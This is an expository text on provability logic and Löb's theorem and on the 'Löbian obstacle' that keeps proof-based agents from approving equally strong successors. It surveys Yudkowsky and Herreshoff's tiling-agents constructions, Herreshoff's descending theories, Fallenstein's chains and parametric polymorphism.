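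Robert Solovay proved in 1976 that GL proves a formula exactly when PA proves every arithmetical sentence of that form, where □ stands for provability in PA. An algorithm can always determine whether GL proves a given formula, although no algorithm can do this for PA. This makes GL a practical tool for agents whose choices depend on proofs about one another.

The procedure looks for a counterexample among finite arrangements of "possible worlds". Each world has access to certain others, and □A is true at a world if A is true at every world accessible from it. Access is transitive, and every chain of worlds ends. No world is accessible from the last one in a chain, so □A is true there for every A, even ⊥. Hence □⊥ → ⊥ is false there, and GL doesn't prove it.

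The Löb axiom holds in these arrangements. Suppose □(□A → A) is true at a world w, but A is false at some world accessible from w. Because every chain ends, there is a last such world v, and A is true at every world accessible from v. Then □A is true at v. Since v is accessible from w, □A → A is also true at v, so A is true at v, which is a contradiction. The axiom is in effect induction along chains that end.

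### Self-reference with only one answer

Dick de Jongh and Giovanni Sambin independently proved in 1975 that GL can eliminate self-reference. Let A(p) be a modal formula in which p occurs only inside □. Then some formula B without p satisfies GL ⊢ B ↔ A(B), and any other fixed point is provably equivalent to B. Several of the sentences discussed so far turn out to have simple equivalents:

| Condition on p | What p is equivalent to claiming | Fixed point |
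|---|---|---|
| p ↔ ¬□p | p is unprovable (Gödel) | ¬□⊥ |
| p ↔ □p | p is provable (Henkin) | ⊤, a sentence that is trivially true |
| p ↔ □¬p | p is refutable | □⊥ |
| p ↔ (□p → q) | if p is provable, then q (Löb) | □q → q |

Gödel's sentence is thus provably equivalent to the consistency of T. The Löb sentence L for φ is equivalent to □φ → φ, the instance of the soundness schema that the theorem is about. Line 6 gives □L → □φ, and since φ implies L, we also have □φ → □L. Replacing □L with □φ in line 1 then gives this equivalence.

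The uniqueness of the fixed point follows from Löb's theorem. Suppose B and C are both fixed points of A(p). If B ↔ C is provable, exchanging B for C inside □ makes no difference, so A(B) ↔ A(C), and hence B ↔ C. This argument works inside GL and gives □(B ↔ C) → (B ↔ C), so B ↔ C follows by Löb's theorem.

Without the restriction on p there may be no fixed point, as with p ↔ ¬p, or every sentence may be one, as with p ↔ p. The theorem also doesn't cover Parikh's sentence about proofs shorter than n symbols, or Rosser's version of Gödel's sentence, because GL can't express the size of a proof.

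### Löb's theorem as a program

When we read proofs as programs, □A becomes the type of code for programs of type A. A program of type □A → A accepts such code and returns a value of type A. Löb's theorem turns any program f of this type into a program u of type A. As Kavvos (2017), in *Intensionality, Intensional Recursion, and the Gödel-Löb axiom*, observes, this is the type of Kleene's second recursion theorem, with

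u = f(⌜u⌝).

For example, suppose f takes the code of a program that returns a number, and returns the length of that code. Then u computes the length of its own source code. The Y combinator has type (A → A) → A, which is Löb's theorem with the boxes erased, and it produces a u that satisfies u = f(u). Here f receives whatever u computes, but not u's code.

The 2016 paper *Löb’s Theorem*, by Gross, Gallagher and Fallenstein, carries out the construction in Agda, another language for machine-checked proofs. Their type H is equivalent to □H → A, so it corresponds to the Löb sentence. Apart from the conversions between H and □H → A, the program has almost the same shape as the Y combinator:

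```
Y combinator     W = λx. g (x x)                   result:  W W
Löb's theorem    h = λc. f (apply c (quote c))     result:  h ⌜h⌝
```

Here c is code for something of type H. `quote` turns c into code for c, as in internal necessitation. `apply` combines the code of a function with the code of its argument, as in distribution, to produce code of type □A for f to use. Necessitation supplies ⌜h⌝, so the program ends by applying h to its own quotation, just as line 10 applies line 7 to line 9. *Gödel coding on fibrations and geminal categories* points out that the standard proof of Löb's theorem therefore uses a fixed-point construction twice, first to get the sentence L and again to get from L to φ.

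Types make the quine harder to write. Its template is a piece of syntax with a hole for another template of the same kind, so a direct description of the template's type would be infinitely long. Gross and colleagues avoid this by packaging the template with its type, so that the hole only has to accept some piece of syntax together with its type. Their program then checks that the type is the expected one before using the template.

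They also prove that a language of this kind can't contain a general interpreter for itself. An interpreter would have type □A → A for every A. Löb's theorem would convert it into a program of every type, including ⊥, which has no programs if the language is consistent. This corresponds to the fact that a consistent T can't prove the soundness schema. The result depends on how the language represents its own types as well as its programs. A self-interpreter exists for Fω, a typed language in which every program terminates, but its code has no separate syntax for types, so the theorem doesn't apply.

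Kavvos's language instead has both an interpreter, `eval`, and Löb's recursion, so every type has a program, but some of those programs run forever. The interpreter also lets Löb's recursion serve as a Y combinator. *On the Semantics of Intensionality and Intensional Recursion* (2017) notes that the second recursion theorem implies the first when an interpreter is available. Applying the second theorem to the function that evaluates its input and passes the result to g gives a u such that u = g(u).

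Some programming languages obtain safe recursion from a rule that resembles Löb's theorem but uses a different modality, ▶, pronounced "later". A value of type ▶A is a value of type A that becomes available one step later. The rule, which nLab's entry *Löb's Theorem* calls Löb induction, is (▶A → A) → A. For instance, if S is the type of endless lists of numbers, the function that puts a 1 in front of a list it will receive later has type ▶S → S, and the rule turns this function into an endless list of ones. Each entry takes only finitely many steps to compute. The identity function doesn't have type ▶A → A, so the rule can't produce the loop Y(λx.x).

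Despite the resemblance, ▶ and □ obey different laws. Anything available now is also available later, so P → ▶P holds. But T does not prove φ → □φ for every φ. Suppose T proved ¬□⊥ → □¬□⊥, which says that consistency implies provable consistency. Since □¬□⊥ implies □⊥ by the Löb axiom, T would prove ¬□⊥ → □⊥ and therefore □⊥, which a sound theory cannot prove.

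## The Löbian obstacle: judging a successor that uses the same theory

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) ask whether a proof-based agent can approve a successor that is also proof-based. In one of their examples, an agent has to set two registers (memory cells that hold numbers). It earns $20 if the numbers have sum 8 and product 12, earns nothing if it leaves the registers untouched, and loses $1,000 for any other setting. A line of arithmetic proves that setting the registers to 2 and 6 earns the $20.

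The agent could also build a second agent and let it handle the registers. The paper calls the builder A1 and the successor A0. A1 takes an action only if it can prove in its theory T that the action will either reach the goal (a payoff of $20) or disturb nothing (a payoff of $0). A0 applies the same test to its own actions, also using T. It seems obvious that A1 should approve A0, since A0 will never touch the registers without a proof that doing so is safe.

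### The missing step

Let Safe(b) be the sentence "if A0 takes action b, the payoff is $20 or $0". The natural argument for building A0, carried out in T, is this:

1. If A0 takes an action b, then □Safe(b). A1 can prove this from A0's source code, which carries out an action only after checking a proof.
2. For every b, □Safe(b) → Safe(b).
3. If A0 takes an action b, then Safe(b), from lines 1 and 2.
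4. If A0 takes an action b, the payoff is $20 or $0, from line 3 and the definition of Safe(b).
5. If A0 takes no action, the registers stay untouched and the payoff is $0.
6. The payoff is $20 or $0, from lines 4 and 5.

The trouble is line 2, which is part of the soundness schema for A0's theory and which A1 has to prove in its own theory. Both theories are T, so by Löb's theorem T proves □Safe(b) → Safe(b) for a particular b only if it proves Safe(b). If b is the losing setting 3 and 3, Safe(b) means that A0 will not choose it. So to prove line 2, A1 would first have to prove for each losing setting that A0 will not choose it, which is what the argument was meant to establish. This is the Löbian obstacle. Giving A0 a stronger theory doesn't help, because a proof that the stronger theory is sound would also show that T is sound.

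A very simple A0 shows what A1 cannot rule out. Suppose A0 searches for a proof of Safe(b), where b is the setting 3 and 3. If it finds a proof, it sets the registers to those values. Otherwise it leaves them alone. This program obeys the rule that every action needs a proof. Let p be the sentence "A0 sets the registers to 3 and 3". Since this setting loses money, Safe(b) is equivalent to ¬p, so p is equivalent to □¬p. This makes p equivalent to its own refutability in T, and therefore to □⊥. So A0 will lose the $1,000 exactly if T is inconsistent. We may be confident that T is consistent, but A1 cannot prove it in T.

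*A simple model of the Loebstacle* shows how an agent can lose out because it can't rule out that PA is inconsistent. Each agent in an endless sequence may quit for a payoff of 0, explode for a payoff of −10, or continue. Continuing earns a small amount (1 for the first agent, ½ for the next, then ¼ and so on) plus the payoff from the next agent's choice. If everyone continues, the first agent gets a total of 2. But suppose the second agent starts by looking for a proof that exploding would bring more than −10. PA is consistent, so it won't find one. If PA were inconsistent, it would find one and explode, leaving the first agent with −9. The first agent can't rule this out in PA, but it can easily prove that quitting brings 0. If 0 is among the payoffs it considers, it quits.

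### Why A1 can't just run A0 first

A1 could avoid line 2 by working out what A0 will do. If it simulates A0 and finds that A0 sets the registers to 2 and 6, it can check the sum and the product itself. But then A1 might as well have set the registers itself instead of building A0.

The simulation is pointless, and if the successor is supposed to be smarter than its builder, it is also impossible, by the Vingean principle. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff named the principle after the writer Vernor Vinge, who in 1993 emphasised how hard it is for people to predict what smarter-than-human agents will do. MIRI's technical research agenda illustrates the difficulty by comparing a military drone with an artificial general that has to run a whole war. Existing methods of program verification might show that the drone obeys certain rules of engagement, but the general will come up with strategies that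 its designers did not think of.

The principle still allows a builder to have good reasons for confidence. The programmers of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, didn't know which moves it would make. But Arbital's *Vingean reflection* points out that they could tell from how it searched through possible games that it was choosing moves in order to win. The corresponding formal rule is that a parent may mention its successor's actions only inside quantifiers. Line 1 of A1's argument follows this rule because it is about every action b that A0 might take and does not identify the one A0 will take.

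Simulation therefore avoids the obstacle only when the successor does no more computing than the parent can do in advance. If A0 has more time, a faster processor or a better search method, A1 has to rely on the general argument, which depends on line 2.

### What A1 can still approve

If T is sound, A0 will never choose a losing setting, so the argument does not show that A0 is unsafe. A1 can also still act on a specific proof it already has, because T proves Prf(n, ⌜φ⌝) → φ for any particular n. A0 could therefore search for a good setting and send A1 the complete proof, which A1 would check before setting the registers. Weaver's *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* suggests a similar restriction for self-modification, under which the new program may only prove theorems and the machine may not rewrite the parts of its code that take actions.

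In some special cases, an agent can also trust successors that use its own theory. In *A simple model of the Loebstacle*, suppose PA proves that every agent starts by checking whether continuing will earn some amount less than the total available from continuing forever. If PA proves that all the agents continue, then each agent's first check succeeds, so they all do continue. This reasoning can be carried out in PA, so PA proves □φ → φ, where φ is "every agent continues". By Löb's theorem, which also creates the obstacle, PA then proves φ, and every agent continues. But the result fails if the agents have to consider exploding before they reach the right check for continuing.

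Finally, A1 can approve a successor, A0, that uses a weaker theory. If A1 can prove that A0's theory is sound, line 2 holds and the argument succeeds. However, A0 cannot prove everything that A1 can.

### The hierarchy T, T+1, T+2, …

Let T+1 be the theory T with the following axiom added for every formula φ(x):

∀n(□_T φ(n) → φ(n)).

This form of the soundness schema covers all values of n at once, so it is stronger than having □_T φ → φ only for one sentence at a time. Line 2 needs the stronger form if A0 has infinitely many possible actions. T+2 adds the same axioms for provability in T+1, and so on.

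An agent that uses T+1 can approve a successor that uses T, since line 2 is then an axiom. That successor cannot approve another that uses T, but it may be able to approve one that uses a weaker theory. PA, for example, can prove the soundness of any finite part of its own axioms. An agent that starts with T+100 can pass control down through successors that use T+99, T+98 and so on, but each uses a weaker theory than the agent that built it.

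We might hope to avoid running out by starting at an infinite level. Let T+ω contain the axioms of T+n for every n. It proves the soundness of T+1, T+2 and each later theory in the sequence, so an agent that uses it can choose a successor as high in the sequence as it likes. But it has to choose some particular n, and from then on the levels are finite:

T+ω, T+1,000,000, T+999,999, …, T+1, T

Using infinite ordinals only postpones the choice. Ordinals continue the counting numbers past the finite, starting with ω, then ω+1, ω+2 and eventually ω+ω and beyond. We can define a theory T+α in the same way for many infinite ordinals α, but each successor must have a smaller ordinal than its builder. Every descending sequence of ordinals is finite, so every such chain of successors ends.

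Each drop in level also makes some mathematics unprovable. A well-known example is a theorem about Goodstein sequences, which Reuben Goodstein studied in 1944. PA+1 proves the theorem and PA does not. A Goodstein sequence starts with a number written as a sum of powers of 2, with the exponents written in the same way. For instance, 4 is 2². Changing every 2 to a 3 and subtracting 1 gives 3³ − 1 = 26, which in base 3 is 2 × 3² + 2 × 3 + 2. Changing the base to 4 and subtracting 1 gives 2 × 4² + 2 × 4 + 1 = 41. The sequence continues with 60 and 83 and keeps growing for an enormous number of steps. Yet Goodstein proved that every such sequence eventually reaches 0.

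The proof uses the fact that ordinals can't decrease forever, which also makes the chains of successors finite. It replaces the base in each term with ω, so 4 becomes ω^ω, 26 becomes ω² × 2 + ω × 2 + 2, and 41 becomes ω² × 2 + ω × 2 + 1. Changing the base doesn't change the ordinal, but subtracting 1 lowers it, so the sequence must stop.

Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed in 1982 that PA cannot prove Goodstein's theorem. *Goodstein revisited* (2014) argues that Goodstein could easily have found a result of this kind in 1944. Goodstein originally titled his paper "A note on Gentzen's theorem", after Gerhard Gentzen's 1936 proof that arithmetic is consistent. Gentzen's proof used induction along the ordinals up to ε₀.

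For each particular starting number n, PA proves that the Goodstein sequence from n reaches 0. PA also proves that it has such a proof for every n. The new axioms of PA+1 let it conclude from this that the sequence reaches 0 for every n. An agent using PA+1 could therefore approve a program that computes a Goodstein sequence for any input and then does something useful. Its PA successor could check that the program finishes on a particular input, but could not prove that it always will.

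### Weaver's puzzle about rational acceptance

Logicians had already studied hierarchies like this from the bottom up. A person who accepts a theory and sees that it is sound should be willing to accept a stronger theory, and then a still stronger one. Weaver, in *Predicativity beyond Gamma_0*, raised a puzzle about such a person several years before Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper. Suppose we can show that a rational person would accept every statement in a certain set. The person should be able to see this too, and therefore accept that the set is consistent. But the statement that the set is consistent may not be in the set, in which case the set did not contain everything the person would accept.

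Weaver disputed a claim about predicativism, the view that sets have to be built up from below. According to the standard account, due to Solomon Feferman and Kurt Schütte, a predicativist can justify every ordinal below one called Γ₀ but not Γ₀ itself. A sequence of smaller ordinals approaches Γ₀, and essentially the same argument leads from each to the next. Supposedly, the predicativist can follow this argument any number of times without ever concluding that it always works. Weaver doubts that this could be true of anyone who understands induction.

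In one version of the account, the predicativist may infer a statement whenever an approved theory proves it, but may not accept the general claim that whatever an approved theory proves is true. Weaver allows that a special limitation could explain this gap. For example, someone who rejects infinite sets might not regard the set of acceptable statements as legitimate. But Weaver finds it hard to imagine plausible beliefs that would let someone see that each statement has an acceptable proof but stop them from accepting all the statements.

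A proof-based agent that uses PA can prove that every instance of Goodstein's theorem has a proof in PA, but it can't conclude that every instance is true. This limitation is implausible for a human reasoner, and we can take this to show that no fixed theory describes everything the person would accept. That answer doesn't work for the agent, because it accepts a statement only if the statement has a proof in T.

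### Three repairs that fail

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff consider three ways to let A1 approve an equally strong A0. Each looks reasonable at first.

One is to loosen the test so that an action passes if it is safe, or provably safe, or provably provably safe, and so on. The diagonal lemma makes it possible to put this into a single sentence OK(b) for each action b:

OK(b) ↔ Safe(b) ∨ □OK(b)

The agents would now require a proof of OK(b) instead of Safe(b). Nothing in the definition requires the chain of provability claims to lead back to an actual proof of Safe(b). The right-hand side is true whenever □OK(b) is, so T proves □OK(b) → OK(b). By Löb's theorem, T then proves OK(b) for any b, so every action passes the test, including the setting 3 and 3. OK(b) is a version of Henkin's sentence, which is equivalent to the statement that it is provable, and is provable for that reason alone.

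Another repair uses an endless tower of theories T₀, T₁, T₂, …, in which each theory trusts the next. Tₙ consists of T together with the soundness schema for Tₙ₊₁. An agent using T₀ could build a successor using T₁, that one could build a successor using T₂, and the sequence would never run out. No theory in the tower has an axiom about its own soundness, but T₀ can derive its own consistency as follows:

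1. Suppose there is a proof of ⊥ in T₀. Raise the index of every theory mentioned in it by one.
2. Each axiom of T₀ turns into an axiom of T₁. For example, "if T₁ proves φ, then φ" becomes "if T₂ proves φ, then φ", with any indices in φ also raised. The sentence ⊥ mentions no theories, so it stays the same, and the result is a proof of ⊥ in T₁.
3. T₀ can verify that this procedure always works, so it proves □_{T₀}⊥ → □_{T₁}⊥.
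4. T₀ has □_{T₁}⊥ → ⊥ as an axiom.
5. Together, these give □_{T₀}⊥ → ⊥, so T₀ proves its own consistency. By the second incompleteness theorem, T₀ is inconsistent.

The tower collapses because it is regular enough for T₀ to turn its own proofs into proofs in T₁. Less regular sequences can exist. According to *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021), Harvey Friedman, Craig Smoryński and Solovay answered a question of Gaifman's by finding that there is a computable sequence of consistent theories in which each theory proves the consistency of the next. *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* (2025) explains that any such sequence must be highly non-uniform, since otherwise the first theory could chain the consistency proofs together and prove its own consistency. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's working version of the tower attaches a condition to each soundness axiom so that T₀ can't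 carry out step 3.

The last of the three repairs also allows several layers of provability but avoids the circular definition. Let □ᵏφ stand for φ with k boxes in front. If T is sound and proves □ᵏφ for some k, then φ is true. So it seems harmless to let an agent take an action b whenever T proves □ᵏSafe(b) for some k ≥ 0.

Suppose A0 follows this rule. If A0 takes action b, A1 can infer that □ᵏSafe(b) holds for some k. But A1's test requires a definite k, and A1 doesn't know how many layers A0 will use. A fixed limit on the number of layers would solve this problem, but if A0 may use up to five layers, A1 needs six to approve A0. The limit then has to fall with each successor, just as the theories in the hierarchy had to get weaker.

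We could instead let both agents accept a proof of the general statement "for some k, □ᵏSafe(b)", which we call C(b). When A0 acts, A1 can infer □C(b), but it needs C(b). Going from □C(b) to C(b) requires another instance of the soundness schema, so the original problem remains.

Weaver describes a simpler case that a rule based on counting boxes misses, and credits Cameron Freer with the suggestion. Let A be a sentence that licenses some action, and suppose an agent has proved A ∨ □A. Either A is true, or it is provable and therefore true, so the agent ought to be free to act. But in general the agent can't derive A, or □ᵏA for any k, from the disjunction.

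Ignoring the boxes altogether would be a mistake. PA proves that if it can prove its own consistency, then it is inconsistent, which in symbols is □¬□⊥ → □⊥. Deleting the first box on each side leaves ¬□⊥ → ⊥, which means that PA is inconsistent.

### Four requirements for a solution

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff set out what a satisfactory way around the obstacle would have to provide:

- Endless succession. An agent should be able to approve a successor that can approve another, without limit and without the agents getting weaker.
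- Coherent general beliefs. If the agent can prove that every instance of a statement is provable, it should be able to prove the general statement.
- Reflective trust. If the agent can prove that it would be able to prove something, it should be able to act on that.
- Equal trust in outside copies. An agent should trust the conclusions of another program that reasons as it does, just as it would trust its own.

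The hierarchy T+n fails the requirement of endless succession. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, the 2013 post that announced the paper, Yudkowsky wants proof at every step of a long succession because separate chances of catastrophic failure at each rewrite would add up. If each rewrite had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of going wrong, the chance of at least one failure in a thousand rewrites would be about 63%. Proofs from true axioms don't accumulate risk in this way, although whether real systems need them is disputed.

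Yudkowsky and Herreshoff ask whether any theory can meet the requirement of coherent general beliefs. Weaver shows that no consistent theory can if it contains PA and a program can recognise its axioms. As with the selector proofs for PA, such a theory proves that, for every number n, it can prove "n does not code a proof of ⊥". If it could also infer the general statement from "every instance is provable", it would prove its own consistency. Weaver still thinks it reasonable for an agent to act when it knows that every instance is provable. This would change what permits the agent to act without changing the theory's theorems.

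Reflective trust matters for statements such as Parikh's sentence. An agent can quickly prove that this sentence is provable, but a proof of the sentence itself is too long to write out. Under its original rule, the agent can't act on such a statement.

Weaver illustrates trust in outside copies with a machine M that builds an assistant M′ to prove theorems for it. Both use the same theory. M′ reports that it has proved A, the sentence that would allow M to act. M can verify that M′ reasons correctly in the theory, so it can conclude □A, but not A. To conclude A, M needs the full proof, even though it can predict that the proof will pass its check.

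M could handle both the long proof and the assistant's report by changing the rule slightly, so that whenever A permits an action, □A permits it too. This is enough for judging one particular sentence. But before letting M′ act independently, M would have to approve every judgement M′ might ever make, which Weaver regards as a much harder problem.

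## Theories that allow endless successors, and what they cost

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 paper also contains two constructions in which a proof-based agent can approve a successor, which can approve another, and so on without end. Marcello Herreshoff's construction repairs the collapsing tower of theories by attaching a condition to each soundness axiom. Benja Fallenstein's keeps every agent in the same theory and slightly weakens what one agent may conclude from another's proofs. In both constructions the theories are consistent and the approvals go through, but each has a drawback.

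### Herreshoff's descending theories

The tower collapsed because its theories were too regular, so Herreshoff made each one slightly different from the next. Let ψ(n) be the sentence "n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZF". ZF is Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, a standard foundation for mathematics and far stronger than PA. The theory T−n consists of PA together with the following axiom for every formula φ(x):

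ψ(n) → ∀x(□_{T−(n+1)} φ(x) → φ(x)).

So if ψ(0) holds, T−0 has the soundness schema for T−1. If ψ(1) holds, T−1 has it for T−2, and so on down.

Each theory's axioms mention the next theory, so the definition never reaches a starting point. The diagonal lemma solves this by providing one formula, with n as a variable, that refers to its own code to describe the axioms of all the theories at once. In *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined*, Stiennon reports a proof by Will Sawin and Fallenstein that exactly one sequence of theories fits such a definition.

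For any particular n, PA can decide whether n codes a contradiction in ZF. If ZF is consistent, as nearly all mathematicians assume, no number does, so PA proves ψ(0), ψ(1), ψ(2) and every other instance. T−n can therefore prove its own condition and obtain the whole soundness schema for T−(n+1), which line 2 of A1's argument needed. An agent that uses T−0 can approve one that uses T−1, which can approve one that uses T−2.

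PA cannot prove the general statement ∀n ψ(n), which expresses the consistency of ZF. ZF proves everything that PA proves, so if PA proved this statement, ZF would prove its own consistency. PA's inability to prove it keeps the theories from collapsing. To convert an arbitrary proof in T−0 into a proof in T−1, we would need to replace each use of ψ(k) with ψ(k+1), and T−0 cannot prove that this always works.

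The proof that T−0 is consistent starts inside ZF, with the assumption that ZF is inconsistent:

1. Some number codes a contradiction in ZF. Let n be the smallest.
2. PA refutes ψ(n) by calculation. The extra axioms of T−n then have a false condition and add nothing, so T−n proves the same sentences as PA.
3. For every k below n, ψ(k) holds. So T−(n−1) is equivalent to PA plus the soundness schema for PA, which is PA+1. The theory above that is equivalent to PA+2, and T−0 is equivalent to PA+n.
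4. ZF can define truth for arithmetic and prove that every PA+n is sound. So T−0 is consistent.

ZF therefore proves that if ZF is inconsistent, T−0 is consistent, or equivalently, that if T−0 is inconsistent, ZF is consistent. Suppose T−0 were inconsistent. ZF could then verify the contradiction and prove that ZF is consistent. By the second incompleteness theorem, ZF can prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent. So T−0 is consistent if ZF is. The rest of the chain is then consistent too, because if T−1 proved ⊥, T−0 would prove that T−1 proves ⊥ and then derive ⊥ by the soundness schema.

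### What T−0 gets wrong

Let E be the true sentence ∀n ψ(n). T−0 proves that E is false. To see why, let Uₙ be the theory T−n with E as an extra axiom.

1. In Uₙ, E supplies the condition ψ(n), so one instance of the soundness schema is □_{T−(n+1)} ¬E → ¬E. Since E is an axiom of Uₙ, it follows that T−(n+1) does not prove ¬E. In other words, Uₙ proves that Uₙ₊₁ is consistent. This argument is the same for every n and needs no calculation, so PA can verify it for all n at once.
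2. Let I be the sentence "every Uₙ is inconsistent", and suppose PA proves I. Each Uₙ contains PA, so it proves that Uₙ₊₁ is inconsistent. By step 1 it also proves that Uₙ₊₁ is consistent. Hence every Uₙ is inconsistent, which is what I says.
3. PA can carry out step 2, so it proves □_PA I → I. By Löb's theorem, PA proves I.
4. PA's theorems are true, so U₀ is inconsistent. T−0 and E together lead to a contradiction, and therefore T−0 proves ¬E.

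The same holds for every T−n. For each number, an agent in the chain can prove that the number does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZF, but the agent can also prove that some number does. Its theory is consistent but not 1-consistent, and therefore not sound.

This can affect what the agent does. Suppose its only aim is to earn the $20 from the two registers. It considers a program that searches for a contradiction in ZF and sets the registers to 2 and 6 if it finds one. T−0 proves that the program will earn the money, but the program will search forever. Agents of this kind may also put off a task forever, a failure known as the procrastination paradox.

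The damage does not extend to Π₁ sentences, which have the form "every number has such-and-such a checkable property". If a Π₁ sentence is false, there is a counterexample that PA can verify, so no consistent extension of PA proves the sentence. Therefore, if T−0 proves that something will never happen, it never will.

### Is the false theorem avoidable?

Results in proof theory show that no computer could generate an endless chain of sound theories in which each proves the soundness schema for the next, even if we replaced ψ(n) with a better condition.

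They concern chains of theories in which each theory has a certain property and proves that the next one has it too. For consistency, Friedman, Smoryński and Solovay found a computable chain of sound theories, but PA cannot prove, as a single general statement, that each theory in such a chain proves the next one consistent. The argument about Uₙ above also proves this limit on PA, since steps 2 to 4 work for any such chain.

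Pakhomov and Walsh (2018), in *Reflection ranks and ordinal analysis*, settled what happens with stronger properties. A theory is 1-consistent if it is consistent with every true Π₁ sentence, which is equivalent to the earlier definition. It is 2-consistent if it is also consistent with every true sentence of the form "for every x there is a y such that …", where the rest is checkable.

| Property each theory proves of the next | Is there a computable chain of theories with this property? |
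|---|---|
| consistency | yes |
| 1-consistency | yes |
| 2-consistency | no |
| proving no false sentence of the form "for every set of numbers, …" | no, and no uncomputable chain either |

The last row covers all extensions of ACA₀, a theory about both numbers and sets of numbers. ACA₀ has the same purely arithmetical theorems as PA.

The proof for 2-consistency uses the statement DS, which says that some program lists a descending chain of theories, starting from a 2-consistent theory T₀, in which each theory proves the next 2-consistent. We reason in a weak theory of arithmetic with DS added. Deleting T₀ from the list leaves T₁, T₂ and so on. Each of these theories also proves the next 2-consistent, and the statement that they do has the form "for every x there is a y", where y codes the required proof. This statement is true and T₀ is 2-consistent, so T₀ is consistent with it. T₀ also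 proves that T₁ is 2-consistent. Together these imply DS, with the remaining list as the example, so DS is consistent with the weak theory. We have shown this using only the weak theory and DS, so the two together prove their own consistency. A theory that proves its own consistency is inconsistent, so DS is false.

The soundness schema for a theory implies that the theory is 2-consistent. So in any computable chain where each theory proves the soundness schema for the next, the first theory is not 2-consistent. Neither is any later theory, since the chain could have started there. Herreshoff's false theorem comes from the choice of ZF, but every chain of this kind has some false theorems. *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* describes a very similar chain due to Albert Visser, which also uses contradictions in ZF and fails to be 1-consistent.

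That paper also answers a question from Antonio Montalbán and Shavrukov about whether an uncomputable chain could get past the limit for 2-consistency. It can, and how complicated the chain must be depends on how we describe its theories. If we describe each theory by its set of axioms, some chain works for which a program can list everything the chain's description leaves out, but no chain works if a program can list the description itself. If we describe each theory by the code of a program that generates it, the simplest chain that works is one level further from being computable. These chains don't help an agent, because it has to compute which theory its successor will use.

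All known descending chains depend on self-reference and devices like ψ(n). The theories that mathematicians use for other purposes, from weak arithmetics through PA to ZF and beyond, seem to be ordered by strength with no infinite descent. According to *On the hierarchy of natural theories*, explaining this is a major open problem, partly because nobody has a mathematical definition of a "natural" theory. The last row of the table is a partial explanation. If we compare theories by that stronger property, infinite descent is impossible even for artificial theories, so every such theory can have an ordinal rank. As far as anyone knows, then, the designer of a chain of agents has to build in an artificial condition unrelated to the agents' task.

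### A sound chain for goals of avoidance

The first row of the table leaves room for sound theories that prove only consistency. Fallenstein, in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, constructs a chain of this kind and applies it to agents. The note came out of a MIRI workshop in December 2013 and describes joint work with Paul Christiano. The theory Sₙ is PA with one extra axiom:

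ψ(n) → "Sₙ₊₁ is consistent".

Here ψ(n) refers to contradictions in ZFC, which is ZF with the axiom of choice. The consistency proof is nearly the same as Herreshoff's. If n were the first contradiction in ZFC, Sₙ would be equivalent to PA, Sₙ₋₁ would be equivalent to PA plus the statement that PA is consistent, and so on back to S₀. Soundness follows because every Sₙ₊₁ is consistent, so the extra axiom of Sₙ is true.

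The derivation of the false theorem does not apply here. It used the soundness schema for ¬E, the claim that a number of a certain kind exists. The consistency of Sₙ₊₁ gives Sₙ only the Π₁ part of the schema, because if Sₙ₊₁ proved a false Π₁ sentence, it would also prove a counterexample and be inconsistent.

An agent using Sₙ can therefore approve a successor using Sₙ₊₁ if the sentence "if the successor takes action b, then the goal is met" is Π₁. Fallenstein's example of a suitable goal is "do not destroy the world". It qualifies if the world is computable and only a limited amount of computation can happen before any given time, since a program could then check whether the world still exists at that time. A goal such as "find a cure at some point" does not qualify, because it requires that a suitable time exist.

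Each agent is weaker than the one before, since Sₙ proves everything that Sₙ₊₁ does and also proves that Sₙ₊₁ is consistent. But the loss is small by one standard measure, the ordinal that proof theorists assign to a theory to reflect its strength. These ordinals cannot rise along the chain, and ordinals cannot fall forever, so from some point on all the theories have the same one. Fallenstein conjectures that every theory in the chain has the ordinal of PA.

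Set theory is also optional. Fallenstein notes that we can replace contradictions in ZFC with contradictions in S₀ itself. The chain is then consistent if PA remains consistent after we add the statement that PA is consistent, then the statement that the resulting theory is consistent, and so on for any finite number of steps.

### Parametric polymorphism

Fallenstein's contribution to the 2013 paper avoids a chain of theories altogether. All the agents use one theory, T_κ, which has the axioms of PA, a new constant κ that stands for some unspecified natural number, and the following axiom for every formula φ(x, κ):

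κ > 0 → ∀x(□φ(x, κ) → φ(x, κ−1)).

In this part, □ means provability in T_κ itself. Under the axiom, if κ is above 0, whatever T_κ proves about κ is true of κ−1. The name "parametric polymorphism" comes from programming, where it describes code that works unchanged for every type of data. Here, a single proof works for every value of κ.

We can show by induction that all the axioms are true of the ordinary numbers, whatever value κ has.

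- If κ is 0, the condition κ > 0 is false, so the new axioms hold automatically. The axioms of PA are true as usual.
- Suppose all the axioms are true when κ is k, and now let κ be k+1. If □φ(x, κ) is true, then T_κ has a real proof of φ(x, κ). By assumption everything T_κ proves is true when κ is k, so φ(x, k) is true. But k is κ−1, so the axiom holds.

T_κ proves a limited form of its own consistency. Taking φ to be ⊥ gives κ > 0 → ¬□⊥. All of T_κ's axioms are true when κ is 0, so it cannot prove κ > 0 and therefore cannot remove the condition to prove ¬□⊥.

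T_κ is also a conservative extension of PA, meaning that it proves no new facts about ordinary arithmetic. If we replace κ by 0 throughout any T_κ proof of a sentence that doesn't mention κ, all the new axioms become trivial and the result is a proof in PA. Herreshoff's T−0, by contrast, proves Goodstein's theorem, while T_κ proves only that the theorem holds if κ > 0.

To use T_κ, an agent needs a goal that it can divide into time steps. Suppose that an agent acting at time t takes an action only if T_κ proves that the action will keep the world safe for κ steps, starting at t. It is considering whether to do something harmless at time t and then hand over control to a successor that applies the same test at time t+1. It can also prove that the successor will find some action that passes, such as shutting everything down. In T_κ, it reasons like this:

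1. If κ is 0, the world has to stay safe for 0 steps, and there is nothing to prove.
2. Suppose κ > 0. If the successor takes an action b, then T_κ proves that b keeps the world safe for κ steps from t+1.
3. By the new axiom, b keeps the world safe for κ−1 steps from t+1.
4. The step at time t is harmless, so the world is safe for κ steps from t.

The successor can repeat the argument at time t+1 to approve a third agent, and the conclusion again has κ steps. Each approval loses one step of safety, but the step the approving agent has just taken makes up for it. The theory and the test stay the same however many successors there are.

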